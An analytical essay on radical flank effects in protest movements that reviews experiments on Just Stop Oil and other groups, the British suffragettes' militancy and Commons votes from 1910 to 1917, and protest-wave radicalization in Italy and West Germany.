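Support for the moderates averaged 69.3 on a 100-point scale when the other group used moderate tactics, and 73.2 when it used radical ones. People's willingness to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions rose from 48.9 to 53.1. The other group's demands did not significantly change any of people's views of the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands made people identify more with the moderates but did not significantly increase their support. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats a group's actions as better evidence about it than its mission statement. If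 so, a group that only demands more will do little to help the moderates through contrast, at least among people who are not activists.

The detailed results weakly support Just Stop Oil's approach. In both experiments, radical tactics helped the moderates more when the radicals' demands were moderate. In the climate experiment, the gain was 5.1 points with moderate demands and 2.6 with radical ones. Neither experiment had enough people to rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

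Dasch and colleagues had participants read invented newspaper articles about two groups. British participants read about groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food, and American participants read about groups opposed to fracking. The main question was whether people liked a peaceful group more when the other group was violent than when it was also peaceful.

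Kane (2025) repeated the British experiment with Americans in *Replication of The Radical Flank*. The table compares all five results. Each effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The sample sizes include people whom Dasch and colleagues assigned to a third version, in which both groups were violent.

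| Experiment | Sample | Support for moderates beside a peaceful group | Beside a radical group | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal rights | 1,116 | 5.01 out of 7 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Climate change | 1,656 | 69.3 out of 100 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| University food, Britain | 485 | 3.36 out of 7 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Fracking, United States | 455 | 3.56 out of 7 | 3.83 | 0.16 (not significant) |
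| University food, repeated in the United States | 127 | Not given | Not given | 0.03 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.14 is small. If you picked one person at random from each version of the climate experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

The replication casts doubt on the British figure but provides little evidence against the smaller ones. With 127 people, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, which excludes 0.50 but includes 0.14. When Kane planned a repeat of the fracking experiment, he calculated that it needed 615 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. The replication had about 64 in each. Its participants also included fewer conservatives and fewer women than the British sample,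 and many missed one of the two correct answers when Kane checked that they had understood the article. I think the five results together suggest a real but small gain, if the readers are like these participants.

The gain may also depend on what people already think. Nearly all the British participants had pro-environmental views. Among the Americans, who were more divided, the moderates gained significantly only with people who already sympathized with the cause. People also supported the violent group less when it was beside a peaceful group than when it was beside another violent one.

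Several features of these experiments favor contrast. Participants read about both groups within minutes, and no politician or newspaper told them that the two were really the same people. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that a longer gap might produce assimilation instead. Stating support also requires little of participants, although Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, found that people's opinions of climate activists were associated with support that required them to give something up.

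The moderates did better beside a radical group than beside a second peaceful one, but nobody tested how they would have done alone. And since every participant read about a moderate group, the experiments can't show whether radicals help more before a moderate group exists. Researchers could partly test this by introducing the moderates weeks after the radicals, which none of these experiments did.

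### A blocked motorway and German headlines

Evidence from real protests avoids some of these problems. From November 7 to 11, 2022, Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) reports YouGov surveys of a nationally representative sample before the campaign and of the same people afterwards. Ozden and Ostarek predicted that Friends of the Earth would gain support.

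In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported that, among 1,415 people, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked within two weeks to more identification with Friends of the Earth and more support for it. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, consider this real-world support for the flank effect very small.

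The survey had no comparison group that missed the blockade, and a United Nations climate conference had opened in Egypt the day before the blockade began. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change generally. In Big Issue, Social Change Lab, a research group that worked on the study, wrote that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth. The study's design supports only the weaker claim in the paper's title, that the two are "linked".

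The German study *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It examined 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups. Fridays for Future mostly held authorized marches, while Last Generation mostly blocked traffic and vandalized property. A language model rated how favorable each text was to Fridays for Future, and the researchers checked samples of its ratings against human ones. They then compared what followed a month of heavy coverage of each group.

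Every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 percent at left-leaning outlets and lowered them by 5 percent at right-leaning ones. News articles across the political spectrum showed a relative gain for Fridays for Future, but only because they grew less favorable to it after heavy coverage of its own protests, not because coverage of Last Generation made them more favorable.

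None of these gains lasted. Over the long run, the odds of a favorable comment at left-leaning outlets rose by 14 percent for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future, but by only 7 percent for every 100 about Last Generation. Commenters are not typical readers, and other events may have influenced both the coverage and the comments. But if contrast fades within weeks, moderates need a bill or a meeting ready when it comes, which is an argument for late action. Whom the government listens to also matters, since a conservative minister may care most about the readers who react badly.

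### What established moderates can lose

An established group has members, donors and access to ministers, and a radical flank puts all of them at risk. The experiments measure only public support, but a minister can cancel a meeting with Friends of the Earth whatever the public thinks of the group. The authorities may also respond with force. Dasch and colleagues cite research by Tompkins that found radical flanks were associated with more political progress, but also with more repression of both moderates and radicals.

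Defenders of late action can reply that a well-known group is harder to mistake for the radicals and can publicly disown them. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical flank increased support for a moderate group only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. A group can publicly distance itself only if reporters will quote its spokesperson, so a movement without established moderates would struggle to do so.

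Moderates may find it harder to disown radicals who used to be their colleagues. The American fracking article presented the two groups as halves of one movement that had split over tactics, while the British article gave no such history. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why the American moderates gained less. This is only a guess, because the articles differed in many other ways, but a moderate group should probably worry more about its own splinter group than about radicals with no ties to it.

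### Officials who refuse to reward disruption

Officials may also refuse to concede because they expect a concession to bring more blockades, including from other causes. The British government's response to Just Stop Oil is one example. Berglund and colleagues found that the number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the group. Moderate negotiators would want this attention, but the Conservative government did not offer them a deal. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, cited Just Stop Oil when justifying new licences and called the opposition Labour Party, which wanted to ban them, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

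In May 2023, more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By July more opposed it, mainly because Conservative voters had changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues attribute this shift to the government's arguments rather than the protests, since few people knew what the protesters wanted. In their July survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 could describe its demand reasonably accurately. By February 2025 opinion had returned to about where it started. By then, courts had sentenced five of the group's members to four or five years in prison.

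One answer is that moderates exist partly to solve this problem, because an official can make a concession to them and deny that the radicals influenced it. That works only if the public believes the denial, which a rival party has every reason to dispute. Another answer is that the concession may come from a different government. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025, after Labour had taken power, that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won a ban on new licences. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the group. Even if the protests helped, the officials who faced most of the disruption did not concede, so this was not bargaining as its defenders describe it.

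### The activist's dilemma

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff argue that activists face a dilemma because the tactics that attract attention also tend to reduce support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports their three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump. After reading about tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property, people identified less with the movement and supported its cause less. Activists were still willing to use such tactics because they believed the tactics would win popular support.

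Feinberg and Willer also worked with Simpson on the flank experiments, and the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because radical tactics can make a movement as a whole less attractive while making one moderate group within it more so. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group using them by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, about four times what the moderates gained. Whether the moderates' gain outweighs that loss depends on which group officials listen to.

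The damage to the cause itself is less certain. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for climate policy or for animal rights more broadly. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar results from Nylund and colleagues, who tested 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the protests reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

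The most realistic test used 100 real British news articles about disruptive environmental protests, many of them about Just Stop Oil. Vandeweerdt and a co-author, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, showed one article each to 2,573 people and none to another 649. In their preliminary results, the share naming the environment as a top national problem rose by 13 percent (apparently meaning percentage points) from a baseline of 13 percent. Support for environmental policies rose by 3 from 47 percent, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 from 54 percent. The fall in environmentalist identity fits the dilemma, but the rise in policy support does not. The researchers asked twelve colleagues which of these two results mattered more. Six leaned toward policy support, one leaned toward identity, and five thought it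 too uncertain to call.

Mayrhofer and colleagues note that studies finding harm have mostly used invented groups, while studies of real groups more often find no effect or a benefit. They suggest that an unfamiliar group annoys people at first, but that the annoyance may fade as they get used to the group. That would favor radical action later in a movement's life, when the public has seen disruptive protests before. But a new radical group is unfamiliar whenever it forms, so the advantage may be slight.

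### An early and a late case in invented numbers

The arguments for early and late action weigh the same four quantities:

net effect = (gain from attention × chance of a concession) − (damage × support at stake)

All the numbers are invented. The gain is what the extra attention would be worth, in arbitrary points, if officials acted on it. The chance is the probability that somebody turns that attention into a concession. The damage is the share of the moderates' support and access that the protest destroys, and the support at stake is the total value of that support and access, in the same points. In the early case there are no moderate organizations, only a few sympathetic scientists and officials whom the protest could put off.

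| Case | Gain | Chance | Damage | Support at stake | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 100 | 5% | 10% | 10 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Late | 40 | 30% | 10% | 60 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Late, with more damage | 40 | 30% | 15% | 60 | 12 − 9 = 3 |

Early action brings a larger gain because hardly anyone has heard of the problem, but most of that gain is wasted. Late action comes out ahead, 6 to 4, because the moderates can use the attention. If the damage from late action is 15 percent instead of 10, all else being equal, early action comes out ahead, 4 to 3. The ranking switches when the damage from late action passes about 13 percent.

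If contrast works, the damage could be negative. In Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, support for the moderates was between 5 and 6 percent higher with radical tactics. Entering that as damage of −5 percent would raise the late case from 6 to 15. But the experiment measured only public support. If the moderates rely mostly on one minister's willingness to meet them, a single canceled meeting could push the damage far beyond 13 percent.

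## The British suffragettes, 1903 to 1918

British suffragettes began going to prison for the vote in 1905, about forty years after other women began petitioning for it. In the decade before the First World War, ministers faced two national organizations. The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS) lobbied and held meetings, while the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) heckled, marched, went on hunger strike and eventually burned buildings. Ministers could therefore have bargained with the moderate NUWSS to quiet the militant WSPU.

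### The movement the suffragettes joined

By July 1884 the Women's Suffrage Journal, a monthly, was already in its fifteenth volume. That issue analyzed a vote in Parliament on whether to include women in that year's reform bill. In 1897 the House of Commons gave a women's suffrage bill a second reading, a vote on the bill's principle, by a majority of 71. The MP who moved it insisted that the question was "in no sense a Party one", according to Hansard's *House of Commons*, part of the official record of debates. This let sympathetic MPs on both sides support the bill, but it also meant that no government felt obliged to find time for such a bill to become law.

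The local suffrage societies federated as the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS) in 1897, and Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) in Manchester in 1903. *Feminism and Democracy* (Holton, 1980) describes the NUWSS as the "constitutional" wing, which supported only law-abiding protest, and says that the WSPU's militancy began with minor civil disobedience. Lovell (2021) objects to calling one group constitutional and the other militant, because a focus on styles of protest hides how complicated both groups were. The labels are still convenient for comparing the effects of those styles.

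The WSPU clearly came late in the moderate movement's organizational development, but somewhere in the middle of its progress on policy, since the Commons had approved women's suffrage in principle and no government had adopted it.

### Interruptions, marches, hunger strikes and arson

In October 1905 Christabel Pankhurst and Annie Kenney interrupted a Liberal meeting in Manchester and chose prison over a fine. More interruptions and arrests followed, and the WSPU grew quickly. Its *Report of the Committee* (1907) shows that spending rose from £124 in the spring quarter of 1906 to £1,252 in the following winter quarter.

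By 1908 the WSPU was also holding huge lawful demonstrations, including one in Hyde Park that drew at least a quarter of a million people by newspaper estimates. Hunger strikes in prison began in 1909, and the government responded with forcible feeding. In *An Army Without Discipline?*, Bearman (2007) studied more than thirty WSPU demonstrations from that year. He concluded that paid employees or "professional" militants carried out or led them, and that the leadership directed the campaign, so militancy was not a spontaneous outburst by ordinary members.

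If he is right, the leaders could also stop militancy, and they suspended it twice, for most of 1910 and again for most of 1911, while MPs considered compromise bills. The first truce ended in November 1910, when Asquith, the Liberal prime minister, called an election that killed the first bill, and police assaulted women who marched on Parliament. The second ended a year later, when he announced a bill to give more men the vote, to which MPs might add women by amendment. The WSPU responded by smashing windows, and did so again on a larger scale in March 1912.

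The suffragettes then turned to arson, and later to bombs. The Knowledge encyclopedia article *Suffragette bombing and arson campaign* cites Bearman's count of at least 337 such attacks in 1913 and 1914. A talk in The National Archives' *Suffrage 100* places 52 of them in May 1913.

### Five votes in the Commons

The compromise bills were called Conciliation Bills, after the cross-party committee of MPs behind them. They would have given the vote to women who met a property qualification. David Shackleton, the Labour MP who proposed the first, said in Hansard's *Parliamentary Franchise (Women) Bill* that it would add about a million women voters "as an experiment" instead of five million.

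| Date | For | Against | Share in favor | The WSPU at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 12, 1910 | 299 | 190 | 61% | Truce |
| May 5, 1911 | 255 | 88 | 74% | Truce |
| March 28, 1912 | 208 | 222 | 48% | Mass window-smashing earlier that month |
| May 6, 1913 | 219 | 266 | 45% | Arson campaign |
| June 19, 1917 | 385 | 55 | 88% | No militancy since August 1914 |

The first three rows are second readings of the Conciliation Bills, the fourth is the second reading of a broader bill, and the last is a vote on the women's clause of the bill that became law in 1918.

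Hansard's *Parliamentary Franchise (Women) Bill* shows that the 320 to 175 vote, which some histories give as the 1910 result, was a separate vote taken minutes later to send the bill to a committee of the whole House. The government had offered no time for such a committee, so the second vote undid the first. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1910) compared the House to a conjurer who produces a white rabbit and then makes it vanish.

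MPs supported suffrage during the truces and rejected it during the violence, as critics of militancy would expect. But the 1911 majority overstates support for suffrage, because many opponents evidently stayed away. Hansard's *Women's Enfranchisement Bill* lists only 343 votes that day, against 489 the year before. The number of MPs voting for suffrage also rose slightly between 1912 and 1913, as the violence got worse.

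### Whether early militancy revived the cause

The strongest argument that the early, milder militancy helped is that it attracted attention. The Open University's *Reflecting on the militant actions of the suffragettes* says that militancy undoubtedly stirred up publicity, but doubts whether all of that publicity was the right kind. In March 1912 the *Westminster Gazette*, a Liberal newspaper critical of the militants, argued that suffragists might have won if they had settled down to quiet work "after the first advertisement by the new methods". Theodore Taylor, a Liberal supporter of the bill, complained in the Commons that the press reported sensational events and overlooked the hundred women who campaigned peacefully for every one who broke a window. If he was right about the press, peaceful campaigners would have struggled to get the same attention by themselves.

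The moderates also grew. According to Knowledge's *National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies*, the NUWSS had spent £60,000 on meetings and propaganda by February 1913 and had more than 500 branches and 100,000 members by 1914, though other histories put its paying membership at little more than half that number. Supporters gave it about £3,577 in connection with a single meeting at the Albert Hall in February 1912, according to its own newspaper, The Common Cause (1912). June Purvis, a biographer of Emmeline Pankhurst, defends militancy as a reasoned response to politicians who had ignored polite requests for decades.

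Martin Pugh argues in *The March of the Women* (2000) that the older suffragists had already won much of the support for women's suffrage before the WSPU was founded. The majority for a suffrage bill in 1897, six years before the WSPU existed, supports him. A bill in 1908 had a larger majority, 179, but many of the MPs were new after the Liberal landslide of 1906, so militancy may not explain the increase. Opponents were also organizing, and Hansard (1909) records a petition from 243,852 women asking the House to reject votes for women. They may have been reacting to militancy, or to the chance that suffrage would soon pass.

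The membership figures don't fully support either side. They cover the years up to 1914, so they can't isolate the effect of early militancy, and they show that arson did not stop women from joining the moderates. In April 1912 The Common Cause said the NUWSS was growing in spite of militancy, but it considered the militants "an intolerable nuisance" and would have said so regardless. The NUWSS was also recruiting hard, which may explain some of the growth.

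Early militancy very probably drew more attention to women's suffrage. It plausibly also led some women to join the NUWSS, though nobody has a figure for how many, because women made curious by the arrests could join a respectable local society without risking arrest themselves.

### Where the votes went in 1912

The bill's defeat in 1912 is the best evidence that later militancy did harm, because historians can trace it MP by MP. The Common Cause published a party breakdown of the votes in 1911 and 1912. The last column shows how much each party's votes changed the bill's overall majority.

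| Party | 1911, for and against | 1912, for and against | Change in majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 145–36 | 117–73 | −65 |
| Unionists (Conservatives) | 53–43 | 63–114 | −61 |
| Irish Nationalists | 31–9 | 0–35 | −57 |
| Labour | 26–0 | 25–0 | −1 |
| Independent Nationalists | 0–0 | 3–0 | +3 |
| Total | 255–88 | 208–222 | −181 |

The Spectator (1912), which opposed women's suffrage, said that window-smashing had played "a very great part" in the bill's defeat. The Common Cause agreed that window-smashing had cost votes, and blamed militancy for the defection of 17 Liberals and 8 Unionists who had formerly favored the bill but voted against it. If eight of these 25 had voted for the bill instead, it would have passed by 216 to 214.

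There is some direct evidence about the MPs' motives. Six MPs had openly urged colleagues to show disapproval of the militants by breaking their promises, and claimed to have changed 33 votes, a figure the NUWSS thought too high. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, voted for the bill but said the violence had done "real harm". Eugene Wason, a Liberal who had supported the two earlier bills, said an anti-suffragist's speech had converted him, and that the militants could only break windows in reply. Viscount Helmsley, an opponent, warned that if the bill passed, the militants would claim the credit. The British government later showed the same refusal to reward disruption in its response to Just Stop Oil.

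But other explanations are also sufficient. The same page of The Spectator (1912) said that the Irish Nationalists had defeated the bill. They wanted the government to spend its time on Home Rule (self-government for Ireland) and feared that a fight over suffrage would break up the Cabinet. The magazine counted 47 Nationalists against the bill, but the names in Hansard support The Common Cause's figure of 35. If those 35 had abstained, the bill would have passed by 21 votes.

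The Common Cause also said that the bill would have passed if a miners' strike had not kept 13 Labour MPs away. That is wrong, because their votes would have brought the total in favour to only 221, one short of the 222 against.

The paper called the Irish turnaround the main cause of the defeat. Yet by its own calculation, which counted a switch of sides as two votes, the bill lost 63 votes among the Irish and 81 among Liberals and Unionists, "mainly" because of militancy. The paper had reasons to overstate either cause. It disliked the militants, but it also wanted to present the defeat as an accident unrelated to the merits of suffrage. And it thought the WSPU was partly to blame for the Irish votes, because the militants had campaigned everywhere against supporters of Home Rule, including those who were suffragists.

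Turnout mattered as well. The paper classed 96 of the 114 Unionists who voted against the bill as settled anti-suffragists, but only 43 Unionists in total had opposed it in 1911. Most of the rise in Unionist opposition therefore came from opponents who turned up, not from supporters who changed sides. The window-breaking may have brought them in to vote. But Asquith had also promised a week of government time if the bill passed, and *The Times* was warning MPs that they could no longer treat the question lightly. This fits the theory, tested on American state suffrage laws, that support falls as the stakes rise.

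Party interests also played a part. Many Liberals expected propertied women to vote Conservative, and some wanted votes for all adults or nothing. Asquith's plan for a wider reform gave them a reason to wait. Arnold Ward, a leading anti-suffragist, said in the debate that this plan, not militancy, had changed the feeling of the House.

The WSPU denied that its militancy had lost any MPs' votes. It pointed out that the miners had done far more damage than the suffragettes, and that Parliament had responded by passing a minimum wage for them. The Common Cause replied that the miners could wreck the whole economy and the WSPU could not. That seems right, and it makes the bargaining argument look weaker. Militancy in 1912 was disruptive enough to annoy wavering MPs, or to give them an excuse to vote no, but not enough to force them to concede.

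The window-smashing probably swung the vote against the bill by more than the 14-vote margin of defeat, counting each MP who switched sides as two votes. Irish politics probably did too. Since removing either would have saved the bill, it makes little sense to argue about which was the real cause. Even if the bill had survived this vote, it might not have become law, because it still had to get through a committee, a third reading and the House of Lords.

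### Labour's help and the Speaker's ruling

The bill's defeat in 1912 changed the moderates' strategy. Every Labour MP who voted had supported it, and within days Millicent Fawcett, the NUWSS's president, suggested that the group consider helping Labour candidates. That year it set up an Election Fighting Fund to support them, mostly against Liberals. Holton gives this alliance much of the credit for strengthening the suffragists' position before the war. It gave a moderate group a lawful way to threaten a government's seats. Militancy may have contributed indirectly to the alliance by helping to defeat the bill, but Liberal delays had been angering Fawcett for years.

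The other route to the vote closed in January 1913. Suffragists had hoped to amend Asquith's franchise bill to include women. According to Hansard's *Franchise and Registration Bill*, the Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, was the first to ask whether the government's own amendments had changed the bill too much for it to continue. The Spectator (1913) reported that the Speaker ruled four days later that adding women would make it a new bill, which the government would have to withdraw. Asquith then dropped it. Militancy had nothing to do with the ruling. Defenders of the WSPU can fairly say that Parliament wasted years of patient lobbying on a point of procedure, and that the worst of the arson came afterwards.

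In May 1913 a broader bill, which would have given the vote to many wives of householders, lost by 47 votes. The votes in Hansard (1913) offer a rough test of whether arson was driving MPs away. Two Liberals supported the bill: Christopher Addison, who had voted against all three Conciliation Bills, and Sydney Buxton, who had withdrawn his support for women's suffrage in 1912. The wider terms probably mattered more to them than the violence. More than fifty Irish Nationalists voted against the bill. Lord Hugh Cecil, a Conservative supporter, told the House that women's suffrage would already be law if a Liberal prime minister had happened to favor it.

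The violence did more visible damage outside Parliament. The Open University's *Were suffragettes terrorists?* describes men attacking WSPU members, shops and offices, and the movement going underground. Bearman, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Row erupts over suffragette tale*, accused historians of ignoring public revulsion at the arson and of accepting the suffragettes' "lies, exaggerations and suppressions". An article in Time likewise argues that former suffragettes helped to play down how violent the campaign had been. A reader's letter in Times Higher Education defends Bearman by distinguishing the militancy of disrupted meetings from the later violence. This distinction makes much of the quarrel between him and the WSPU's admirers easier to settle, because evidence that arson repelled people does not show whether heckling did.

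### The war and the 1918 Act

When war broke out in August 1914, the WSPU stopped its attacks, and on August 10 the home secretary announced an amnesty for suffragette prisoners. Hughes-Johnson's *'Keep your eyes on us because there is no more napping'* shows that some suffragettes broke with Pankhurst's patriotic line and kept campaigning for the vote in organizations of their own.

The government returned to voting reform because millions of men serving as soldiers or war workers risked losing their votes at the next election under a rule that voters must have lived in one place for a year. A cross-party conference chaired by the Speaker recommended that the new law also give some women the vote. The Commons approved the bill in principle by 329 to 40 in May 1917. In June it backed the women's clause by 385 to 55, according to UK Vote 100's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2017).

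The Act of February 1918 gave the vote to women over 30 who met a modest property qualification or whose husbands did. Most politicians had expected it to enfranchise about 6 million women. UK Vote 100 puts the actual number at 8.4 million, or 43 percent of the electorate.

The WSPU's admirers argue that fear of renewed militancy helped to produce this result. The argument has a real basis, because the suffragettes had twice become more destructive, in November 1911 and January 1913, after a plan to enfranchise more men had set back women's suffrage. In 1917 ministers were again proposing to enfranchise more men. They knew that the WSPU had only suspended its campaign, and few can have wanted to send women back to prison just after a war.

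But this is an inference about what ministers feared, and their statements suggest the opposite. When Asquith announced in March 1917 that he had changed his mind, he said that there had been no militancy since the war began, so nobody could claim that Parliament was giving in to violence. The truce made it easier to concede, as the bargaining argument predicts. By then the WSPU's leaders were also loudly supporting the war, which made their old threat less believable.

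Most of the obstacles of 1912 had also disappeared by 1917 for reasons unrelated to militancy. Lloyd George, who had voted for the last two Conciliation Bills, had replaced Asquith as prime minister. A coalition was in power, so no party had to take the electoral risk alone. Parliament had passed Home Rule in 1914, though the war delayed it, so the Irish Nationalists no longer needed to protect it from a suffrage debate. The new bill covered many more women than the Conciliation Bills, which eased Liberal fears of creating a million Conservative voters.

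*Extension of the franchise* (Church Times, 2017), a reprint of a June 1917 comment, says that the war had encouraged every country to extend the franchise. This is more convincing than the popular idea that women earned the vote through war work, because the age limit excluded most of the young women who had made munitions. Lord Henry Cavendish-Bentinck, who had also supported suffrage before the war, told the House that he did not base women's claim on their war work at all.

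Fear may have discouraged ministers from leaving women out altogether, but it can't explain much of a majority of 330. This is the weakest of the three claims for or against the militants because there is little direct evidence for it.

### How the effect changed between 1905 and 1918

Moderate organizations existed throughout these years, so the whole militant campaign was late on the organizational scale. Yet militancy seems to have helped the moderates at first, by drawing attention to a cause that MPs found easy to support and then ignore. It appears to have hurt them in 1912, when a few wavering MPs could decide a bill. The policy stage predicts this change better than the organizational scale does, because the moderates had much less to lose when no government was offering time for a bill than when a vote might lead to a law.

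The early militants mostly interrupted meetings and the later ones destroyed property, so the harm in 1912 might have come from the tactics rather than the timing. We can't separate the two effects because there was no mass window-smashing in 1905, and militants did not limit themselves to heckling in the weeks before the 1912 vote.

The truces provide limited evidence about timing. MPs voted for a suffrage bill in both 1910 and 1911, when the suffragettes were already famous and the WSPU was holding back. In those two years, the moderates may have benefited from earlier militancy without being harmed by new militancy. If so, they were best served by a radical group that had already shown what it could do and then stopped while they negotiated. This required radical leaders who could order a halt and a government that would use the time, but Asquith's government did not use it.

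## Why radical groups often form late

Emmeline Pankhurst founded the WSPU six years after the moderate suffrage societies had federated, and many other radical groups have appeared when their movements already had established organizations. Some form when a wave of protest is shrinking and few people except the militants remain. Others form when moderate organizations settle into a routine and frustrated members leave. The difference matters for flank effects because radicals who remain after a wave declines may have no moderates around to use the pressure they create, while those who leave a healthy organization start with a strong moderate counterpart.

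### When a wave of protest shrinks

A protest wave is a period in which protest spreads across groups and places, peaks and declines. Tarrow (2011), in *Power in Movement*, attributes the decline largely to exhaustion. Protest is exhilarating at first, but it takes time, carries risks and leads to quarrels over methods. The least involved participants tend to leave first, and they are usually more moderate than the committed core.

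A movement can come to look more extreme simply because peaceful participants leave faster than militants. Suppose a wave has 10,000 participants at its peak, of whom 500 favor violence. Two years later, nine in ten of the peaceful participants have left, but only one in five of the militants. That leaves 950 peaceful participants and 400 militants. The militants' share has risen from 5 to about 30 percent, although there are fewer of them and nobody has changed their mind.

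Leaders can then either soften their demands and try to compromise while they still have some numbers behind them, or take a harder line to keep the militants. Different leaders choose differently, so the movement splits. New groups add to the competition. In an earlier book on Italy, Tarrow argued that groups that join after the crowds have gone can win a place in the movement only through radical actions that don't need many people.

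Governments usually encourage the division between moderates and radicals. Democratic governments seldom repress everybody, and more often make concessions to some groups and arrest members of others. According to Tarrow, this can push moderates toward the conservatives and drive radicals into smaller, more violent groups.

When moderates leave, the people who remain may also behave differently. *The Dynamics of Protest Radicalization* (Hobbs and Onursal, 2025) uses formal models to argue that enough moderates at a protest can restrain radicals from escalating, and data from the Mass Mobilization Project supported the hypotheses derived from those models. If this is right, the 400 militants in the example would be more dangerous than the original 500, because far fewer people would be there to restrain them.

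Contact between leaders may matter as much as numbers. Tarrow describes Eitan Alimi's comparison of two campaigns by Israeli settlers against evacuations. The campaign over the Gaza Strip stayed largely nonviolent, which Alimi credits to leaders who kept talking to each other and agreed on rules. By the evacuation of Amona, a West Bank outpost, in February 2006, that coordination had broken down and the protest turned violent. But the settlers had just lost Gaza, which might have made them angrier and less willing to listen to their leaders anyway.

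### Violence by phase in Italy and West Germany

Researchers study these patterns with event data. They collect reports of protests, usually from newspapers, and classify each protest by date and form. Della Porta and Tarrow (1986), in *Unwanted Children*, examined political violence in Italy from 1966 to 1973, a wave that began with university occupations and spread to the factories. Koopmans, in *Democracy from Below*, analyzed more than 3,000 protest events in West Germany between 1965 and 1989, a period with two waves. The table compares the main results of both studies, as quoted in Donatella della Porta's *Competitive escalation during protest cycles*.

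| Phase | Violence in Italy | Radical action in West Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | An average share of protests | At its highest, around 1968 and 1981 |
| Growth | A low share, although the number of violent protests rises | Falls, while demonstrations increase to peaks in 1972 and 1983 |
| Decline | A high share, and the number is still rising | Returns, but not to its first peak |

Both studies found radical action at the start, which contradicts the idea that protest begins peacefully and turns violent only when it fails. In Italy, violence was most prominent at the end of the wave, while in West Germany the late revival was weaker than the first outburst. Some of this difference may come from definitions, since Koopmans's "radical" actions seem to include disruption that stopped short of violence.

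The kind of violence also changed. Early in the Italian wave, it was mostly small-scale and unplanned, such as a clash with police during an occupation. Late in the wave, small groups of militants more often attacked individuals. Violence was present from the beginning, but organizations that specialized in it generally came later. This matters for flank effects because a scuffle at a large march doesn't give the public a separate radical group to compare with the moderates.

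Newspapers may exaggerate the pattern. Oliver and Myers, in *The Coevolution of Social Movements*, warn that the media under-report movements at the beginning and end of a wave and over-report them in the middle, when the issue is fashionable. Suppose that 10 percent of protests are violent throughout the wave and that newspapers report all of them. If newspapers report 90 percent of the peaceful protests at the peak but only 40 percent at either end, violence will appear to make up 11 percent of protests at the peak and 22 percent at either end, even though its true share never changed.

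Fading press interest should reduce the number of violent events reported, but in Italy that number kept rising. The late increase in violence there was therefore probably real, although the rise in violence's share of all protests may be overstated.

Della Porta and Tarrow attribute much radicalization to competition between groups, while Koopmans puts more weight on the state. In a later essay, which Tarrow quotes, Koopmans predicts that radicalization will dominate if a government gives protesters little access, represses them and refuses to reform. Comparisons between countries give his view some support. Della Porta found that small groups radicalized in both Italy and West Germany, but that violence spread further in Italy, where the state was more hostile to challengers and the left also faced a violent neo-fascist movement. *Dealing with Violent Protest in West Germany and the Netherlands*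 (2021) concludes that the West German political system was worse than the Dutch one at integrating its critics, and so fostered a radicalization that the Netherlands avoided.

Comparing three countries that differ in so many ways can't show which explanation is right, and the two are compatible. Oliver and Myers tried several simple mathematical models of protest waves and found that many theories can explain why protest rises but few can explain why it falls. Competition between groups and responses from outside the movement were among the few mechanisms that could produce rises and falls like those in real data. They acknowledge that a model that reproduces a pattern may still have the wrong cause.

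### A second Italian wave

The Italian evidence has a more serious problem. Della Porta and Tarrow's data end in 1973, but most of Italy's left-wing armed violence came later. Tarrow treated this later violence as the long aftermath of the wave he and della Porta had studied. Edwards, in *Autonomia and the political*, argues that it belonged to a second wave, from about 1972 to 1979.

This second wave had its own mass following. In March 1973, workers occupied FIAT's Mirafiori factory in Turin in defiance of a contract the unions had agreed to. Households across the northern cities and Rome refused to pay higher bus fares and electricity bills, young people took over empty buildings, and in 1977 students occupied universities across the country. By Edwards's count, the yearly number of demonstrations did not fall below its 1973 level until 1979.

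Armed groups grew at the same time. The Red Brigades, the best-known of them, had existed since 1970. More than 75 percent of the recorded armed actions by other left-wing groups took place from 1977 to 1979. Prima Linea, which became the second largest armed group, split from a radical left-wing organization at the end of 1976, when the second wave was near its height. Given these dates, competition for a dwindling pool of activists can't explain why the armed groups formed, although it may help explain what they did afterwards.

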